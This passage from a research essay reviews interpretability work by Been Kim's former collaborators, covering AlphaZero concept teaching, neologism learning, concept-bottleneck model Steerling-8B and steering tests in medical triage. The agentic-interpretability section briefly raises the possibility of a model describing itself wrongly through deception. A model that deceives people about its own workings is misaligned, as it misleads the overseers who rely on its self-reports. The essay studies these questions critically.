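Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

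In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pushed pawn weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

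The study had no comparison group or untaught concept, as Schut confirms in the thesis. The players may have improved because they learned to look for the kind of move chess engines play, or because they had practiced. Schut replies that top players already work with engines regularly, and that a general improvement would also be valuable. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the players learned these particular concepts. Testing each player on some untaught concepts as well would have helped separate these explanations.

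Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence that strong chess networks move away from human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers.

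### New words for a language model

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts by example partly because they could not describe them well. They were unsure exactly what even the bishop puzzle had in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed creating new words, or neologisms, for such concepts.

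They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so interpretability is a problem of communication. A useful word leaves out most detail but is still informative, and it combines with other words. A new word also helps keep people from reading their own concepts into the machine. OpenAI researchers, for example, found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive and called it a "sentiment neuron", a name that invites people to assume the network's concept of sentiment is the same as theirs.

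Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept at length, but argue that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to describe one each time. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that we can't understand AI without them, as the title claims. They also reject the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve, arguing that models with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. The chess study offers some support for this.

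Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added one new word and started it with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single". They then added "Give me a [new word] answer" to 700 questions and trained only the new embedding, to make answers showing the concept more likely and the model's usual answers less likely.

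They measured success by how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples the word closed:

gap closed = (result − usual) ÷ (training examples − usual)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for a "single-sentence" word averaged 1.2. The trained word closed 98% of this gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, trained words closed an average of 92% of the gap. The weakest result was 36%, for long answers.

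The frozen model could also describe its new words, although it had never seen a definition. When the researchers asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers checked the descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. Longer descriptions, which another model had summarised from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first synonym Gemma offered closed only 25%.

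Some synonyms worked even though a person would be unlikely to choose them. Gemma's list of synonyms for the single-sentence word included "lack", which Hewitt and colleagues call a machine-only synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, so it is unclear whether other companies' models would respond the same way.

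Most of these concepts already have ordinary names, so the experiment mainly shows that a new word can teach a model a human concept, whereas the chess study was an attempt to teach people a machine's concepts. One further test used something closer to a machine's own concept, namely answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. A new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, the examples worked better, at 92% against 74%.

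In December 2025, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry compared neologism learning with fine-tuning in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They work at Columbia, where Hewitt teaches. Using Mistral 7B, they trained one new word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to young schoolchildren. For fine-tuning, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the model. LoRA adjusted 3.4 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a new word.

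| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% (86.9% by median) | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The new words beat fine-tuning, but Park and colleagues did not look for the best fine-tuning settings, and their fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The plain instruction is a more informative comparison. It did about as well as the new word for short answers and better for children's answers, so a new word offers little extra control for concepts that people can already describe. The two words also combined poorly, which is evidence against one of their main claimed advantages, though Hewitt and colleagues had reported better results combining words in Gemma.

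### Letting the model explain itself

If a model can describe its new words, it might also teach them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) set out this wider goal in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They define agentic interpretability as a conversation in which the model works out what the user knows and actively helps the user understand the model. In one of their imagined examples, a version of AlphaZero that can talk finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then chooses puzzles and explanations to suit.

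The main objection is that a model's description of itself may be wrong, either by mistake or through deception. Kim and colleagues largely accept this. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect a model's internals. They also argue that people should learn what they can while models are mostly cooperative, as they judged them to be in mid-2025. They propose, but do not test, questioning a model while altering its internal activations and comparing its answers with the changes made. The test with "lack" partly answers the objection for single words, since it checks a description against behaviour. A long conversation is harder to check because the user's replies change the model's later responses, and no two users will have the same conversation.

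### Models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can run such checks more easily with a model in place of the human learner, but the chess study shows the risk that people won't learn what a model can. The teachability filter had tested the concepts on a student network before the grandmasters saw them, yet the grandmasters did not improve on 5 of the 13. With so few puzzles for each concept, bad luck could explain some of these failures. But Schut also noticed that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. The scores count these answers as wrong without showing that the grandmasters had found the idea.

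Kim and colleagues accept language models as substitutes for users to some extent, but still want to know whether an explanation helps people with a real task, such as finding a model's faults faster. Hewitt and colleagues evaluated new words using word and sentence counts and Gemini's ratings of the answers. By those measures, "lack" is a fairly good description of a short answer, though it would probably mislead a person. A direct test would be to give people a model's description of a word and have them predict the model's next answers, much like the human-grounded evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017.

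## What the six worked on before and after

All six researchers had published on related questions before their first papers with Kim:

- Julius Adebayo's 2016 master's thesis at MIT, *FairML*, presented tools for finding out how much an opaque model relies on inputs such as race or sex.
- Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017) that changes too small for a person to notice could alter an image's saliency map without altering the prediction.
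- Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet tend to go by texture rather than shape, so they may label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.
- Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed two measures of explanations in early 2019, a few months before Yeh's first internship at Google. Infidelity is the error an explanation makes in predicting how the output responds to changes in the input. Sensitivity is how much the explanation shifts when the input barely changes.
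- John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for probes in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe on those labels too. If it learns them almost as well as real parts of speech, its accuracy says little about the language model.
- Lisa Schut and colleagues worked in 2021 on counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. They used the model's uncertainty to keep the altered inputs realistic, and the work became a chapter of Schut's thesis.

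### Adebayo's turn against post-hoc explanation

Adebayo's work changed the most. After years of testing explanations of finished models, Adebayo cofounded Guide Labs, where Adebayo is chief executive. The company builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start. In the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026), Adebayo compares post-hoc interpretability to reading tea leaves.

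The essay starts with the randomization test, showing maps from 15 feature-attribution methods for a network whose last layer has random weights. Many of the maps still look plausible. Adebayo then makes the same case against sparse autoencoders, citing experiments in which random versions matched trained ones on several measures. Adebayo concludes that better tools will not solve the problem, because ordinary training does not make a model organise its knowledge in a form that a tool could recover.

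The test supports less than this, because two of the methods passed it in 2018. The essay's example also scrambles only the last layer, which, as Binder and colleagues had argued, may barely change even a faithful map. The argument about training is stronger and does not depend on how any particular method performs.

### Concept bottleneck models and Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' alternative builds on a method that Kim helped develop. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh, Kim and colleagues split a classifier into two parts. The first predicts concepts from the input, and the second predicts the label from those concepts alone:

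input x → concepts c → label y

A person can therefore read the concepts, correct one and see what changes. Suppose a model scores knee damage as 2 × (narrowed joint) + 1 × (bone spurs), and rates an X-ray 0.9 for the first concept and 0.8 for the second. The score is 2.6. If a radiologist sees no bone spurs and sets that concept to 0, the score falls to 1.8. However, someone has to label the training data with concepts, and a fixed list may leave out something the task needs.

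Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how Guide Labs adapted the idea for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Adebayo supervised the project. The model works as follows:

1. Before training, a language model tagged 44 million passages of text. The team grouped the tags into about 33,700 concepts, and a second model used them to label all 11 billion passages in the training data.
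2. A transformer, the usual core of a language model, turns each word fragment and its context into a list of numbers, h. An ordinary model would predict words directly from h.
3. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

   h = k + u + ε

   Here k is the sum of the vectors of the labelled concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is, from 0 to 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts that the model forms without labels, and ε is whatever remains.
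4. The score of a candidate word y, whose output vector is W_y, is then

   score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

If "court" scores 5, for example, 3 points might come from labelled concepts such as tenancy law, 1.5 from unlabelled ones and 0.5 from the remainder. The split is exact, whereas TCAV has to estimate a concept's direction after training.

The labels apply to whole passages, so training combines a concept's activations at the individual word fragments that the model has to fill in:

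activation for the passage = 1 − Π(1 − activation at each fragment)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the passage gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. Another penalty discourages duplication of the labelled concepts by the unlabelled ones.

Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The transformer that decides which concepts to activate is as opaque as any other. A concept can also encode more than its label suggests. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" might also encode gender, which would make the label misleading even if the arithmetic were correct. They report that 88% of the score passes through concepts rather than the remainder, but this figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts. Someone still has to interpret the unlabelled ones post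 hoc, after training.

The team tested its concept names on people. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept and tried to name it. They judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. Annotators then rated possible names without knowing where they came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts. This is human-grounded evaluation of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended, but it tests the list of concepts rather than the trained model. Madsen and colleagues had another language model judge whether Steerling's concepts promote words that match their names, and it gave them an average of 3.77 out of 5.

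### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, to find out how much the layer hurts performance. Some models predicted the next word, and others, like Steerling, filled in blanks. The layer only slightly changed how quickly models improved with more computing power. Four measures of interpretability also improved with more computing power: how accurately the model detected concepts, how cleanly it separated labelled concepts from unlabelled ones, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how well the concepts' names matched the words.

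The evidence on separation is weaker than the headline suggests. Separation was measured by overlap, where lower is better. Steerling scored 1.55, better than the 2.16 forecast from computing power alone, and Madsen and colleagues emphasise this result. But it did much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second forecast, which also took account of model size and the amount of text, and had fitted the small models more closely. After Steerling was trained to follow instructions, its overlap rose to 2.86.

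Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction training, Steerling scored 33.6% on a different set of six tests, where five comparable models scored between 27.9% and 55.4%. The team did not train an ordinary model of the same size on the same text, so the estimate of how much the concept layer lowers performance at 8 billion parameters is extrapolated from smaller models.

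### Can people correct Steerling through its concepts?

If the concepts are part of the computation, changing them should change what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues steered Steerling towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's vector to the model's internal activations. A judge model scored how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.03 without steering and 1.07 with it. The score with steering rose to 1.25 after further training that included responding to steering.

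Steering also made the text less fluent. On a score combining both qualities, the improved model reached 1.15, while naming and describing the concept in the prompt had given 1.16, even with the earlier version of the model. Park and colleagues had found a similar result with new words.

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested steering on a harder task, correcting a model's mistakes in medical triage, which means picking out patients who need urgent help. One physician had written 132 cases that contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Steerling caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and set their activations to new values.

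| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero, the best of five fixed levels | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values typical of correct detections | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Steering did more harm than good, and steering the hazard concepts worked no better than steering random ones (p = 0.84). Oddly, switching hazard concepts off worked better than switching them fully on. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, and suggest that most of the relevant information bypasses the labelled concepts.

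This result is serious evidence against the claim that people can fix Steerling by editing its concepts, but the test has weaknesses. Steerling was poor at the task even before steering, flagging 36% of the physician's hazardous cases and 24% of the harmless ones. The researchers also appear to have generated its answers partly at random. If each answer independently had a 36% chance of flagging the case, about 30 of the 85 misses would become detections and about 30 of the 47 detections would become misses, which is close to the random-concept results. The study did not include a second run without steering, which would have shown how much of the change was noise.

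Basu and colleagues also changed activations only in the concept layer, while the method in the August paper adds a concept's vector at several layers of the transformer. They describe the concept list as medical, although only 8% of it is about medicine. The two sets of results are compatible regardless, because making a model write about coffee is easier than making it judge a patient correctly.

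The study's best result fits poorly with Adebayo's essay because it came from a post-hoc method applied to an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers added a direction estimated from the model's activations, much as one might use a CAV, and corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards while losing 4 of 65 correct detections. They did not have time to run the random control at the same strength, and the two models compared differ in other ways, so the result does not show that post-hoc methods are better in general.

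In the same month, Guide Labs reported a more favourable result in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), where changing concepts reduced the share of harmful requests that Steerling answered harmfully from 80% to 29%. The team suppressed the concepts behind harmful answers and copied in the pattern of activations that goes with "I cannot help with that". This is good evidence that the concept layer can control the output, but weaker evidence that the individual concepts are named correctly, because copying a whole pattern would work even if every name were wrong. The post gives neither the steered model's refusal rate on harmless requests nor a control with random concepts, and Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability. In their August paper, Madsen and colleagues do not cite the clinical study, but they report that an earlier version of Steerling responded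 poorly to steering.

### Schut's tests of concept vectors

Adebayo's team lists TCAV among the methods that only approximate what a model represents. Schut has kept using concept vectors but has tested what they can show. One chapter of Schut's thesis examines three assumptions behind these vectors. It comes from a 2025 paper that Schut wrote with Angus Nicolson, Alison Noble and Yarin Gal, without Kim.

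One assumption is that a vector stands for a single concept. Schut and coauthors made images of coloured and patterned shapes, so they knew which features defined each class. In one version of the training data, every red shape was a triangle. TCAV then gave red a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of that class's definition. The network classified about 95% of these images correctly, so it probably did not rely on red. Instead, the vector for red pointed partly in the same direction as the vector for triangles.

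An invented example shows how this makes TCAV scores misleading. Suppose the triangle vector is (1, 0), the red vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the network responds only to triangles, with a gradient of (1, 0). The sensitivity to red is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is positive, so the image counts towards red's TCAV score.

The second assumption is that a concept means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. When the example images showed stripes only on the left, the resulting vector represented "stripes on the left". The third is that the choice of layer doesn't matter. In a network trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones, even though a classifier could detect stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested.

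The t-test that Kim and colleagues built into TCAV does not detect the problem with red, because the score for red really is higher than the score for random images. In another chapter, Schut studied how four open language models handle languages other than English. The models often selected nouns and other content words in English before translating them. When Schut steered the models to check this, vectors made from English text worked better than vectors made from text in the target language.

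### The other four

Hewitt has also kept working on both concepts and testing. In 2023, before working with Kim, Hewitt introduced Backpack language models, which give each word several vectors that people can inspect. Madsen and colleagues cite them as related to Steerling. Hewitt continues to work on new words at Columbia, where Park and colleagues made their comparison with fine-tuning.

Geirhos has mostly continued to work on testing, more often of models than of explanations. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), by Thaddäus Wiedemer, Geirhos and colleagues, including Kim, tests Google's video generator Veo 3 on tasks it was not trained to do, such as finding edges and solving mazes. The paper measures what the model can do but does not explain how, so it is closer to Geirhos's 2018 work on texture than to the joint papers on interpretability.

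Yeh and Ghorbani moved away from concepts. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues published a method that explains a language model's output by tracing it to the training examples that influenced it. The following year, Yeh co-wrote *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, which uses explanations written by a large model to train a smaller one. These explanations are a training tool and need not help anyone understand the model.

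Ghorbani is best known for Data Shapley, a method developed with Zou that measures how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. It uses the same rule for sharing credit that Yeh and Kim applied to concepts. Data Shapley appeared in 2019, the same year as ACE, so Ghorbani was already pursuing this interest while working with Kim. In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou applied the rule to the parts of a network and found that removing just 30 filters from Inception-v3 destroyed its accuracy. This continued the search for what a network relies on, with filters rather than concepts as the units.

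### Influence or selection

These records suggest that the interest in testing was partly due to selection. Adebayo and Ghorbani were probing models and explanations before Kim's papers on TCAV and the randomization tests appeared. People with such interests and Kim's group had good reason to choose each other.

The order of events is less helpful for the others, because they could have read Kim's work before they met her. Hewitt's random labels for probes resemble the shuffled labels in the 2018 saliency study, which came out a year earlier. Even if Hewitt took the idea from that study, it would have come from a paper rather than a mentor. Random controls have also spread well beyond Kim's circle. Basu and colleagues used one, and their team included none of the people discussed here.

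Concepts are a better test of Kim's influence, since none of the six had explained models in terms of concepts in the earlier work listed above. Hewitt came closest, with probes for properties such as parts of speech. Adebayo's later turn to concepts is not strong evidence of Kim's influence, because all of their joint papers were tests of explanations, and in the last of them TCAV helped only people who had been warned what to look for. In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues extended concept bottlenecks to models that generate new data, and Ismail later led the design of Steerling's architecture. The 2024 work developed from Kim's 2020 paper, but Ismail was the more direct influence on Steerling.

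The case for personal influence is strongest for Schut. Before the internship, Schut worked on explanations that people could understand, but not on concept vectors. Afterwards, Schut used concept vectors in chess and language models, and tested the assumptions behind them in a project without Kim. Schut is also the only one of the six who credits Kim in print with teaching them about interpretability. But concept vectors were widely used by then, and Gal, who supervised Schut's thesis, was a coauthor of both the 2021 paper and the tests of CAVs.
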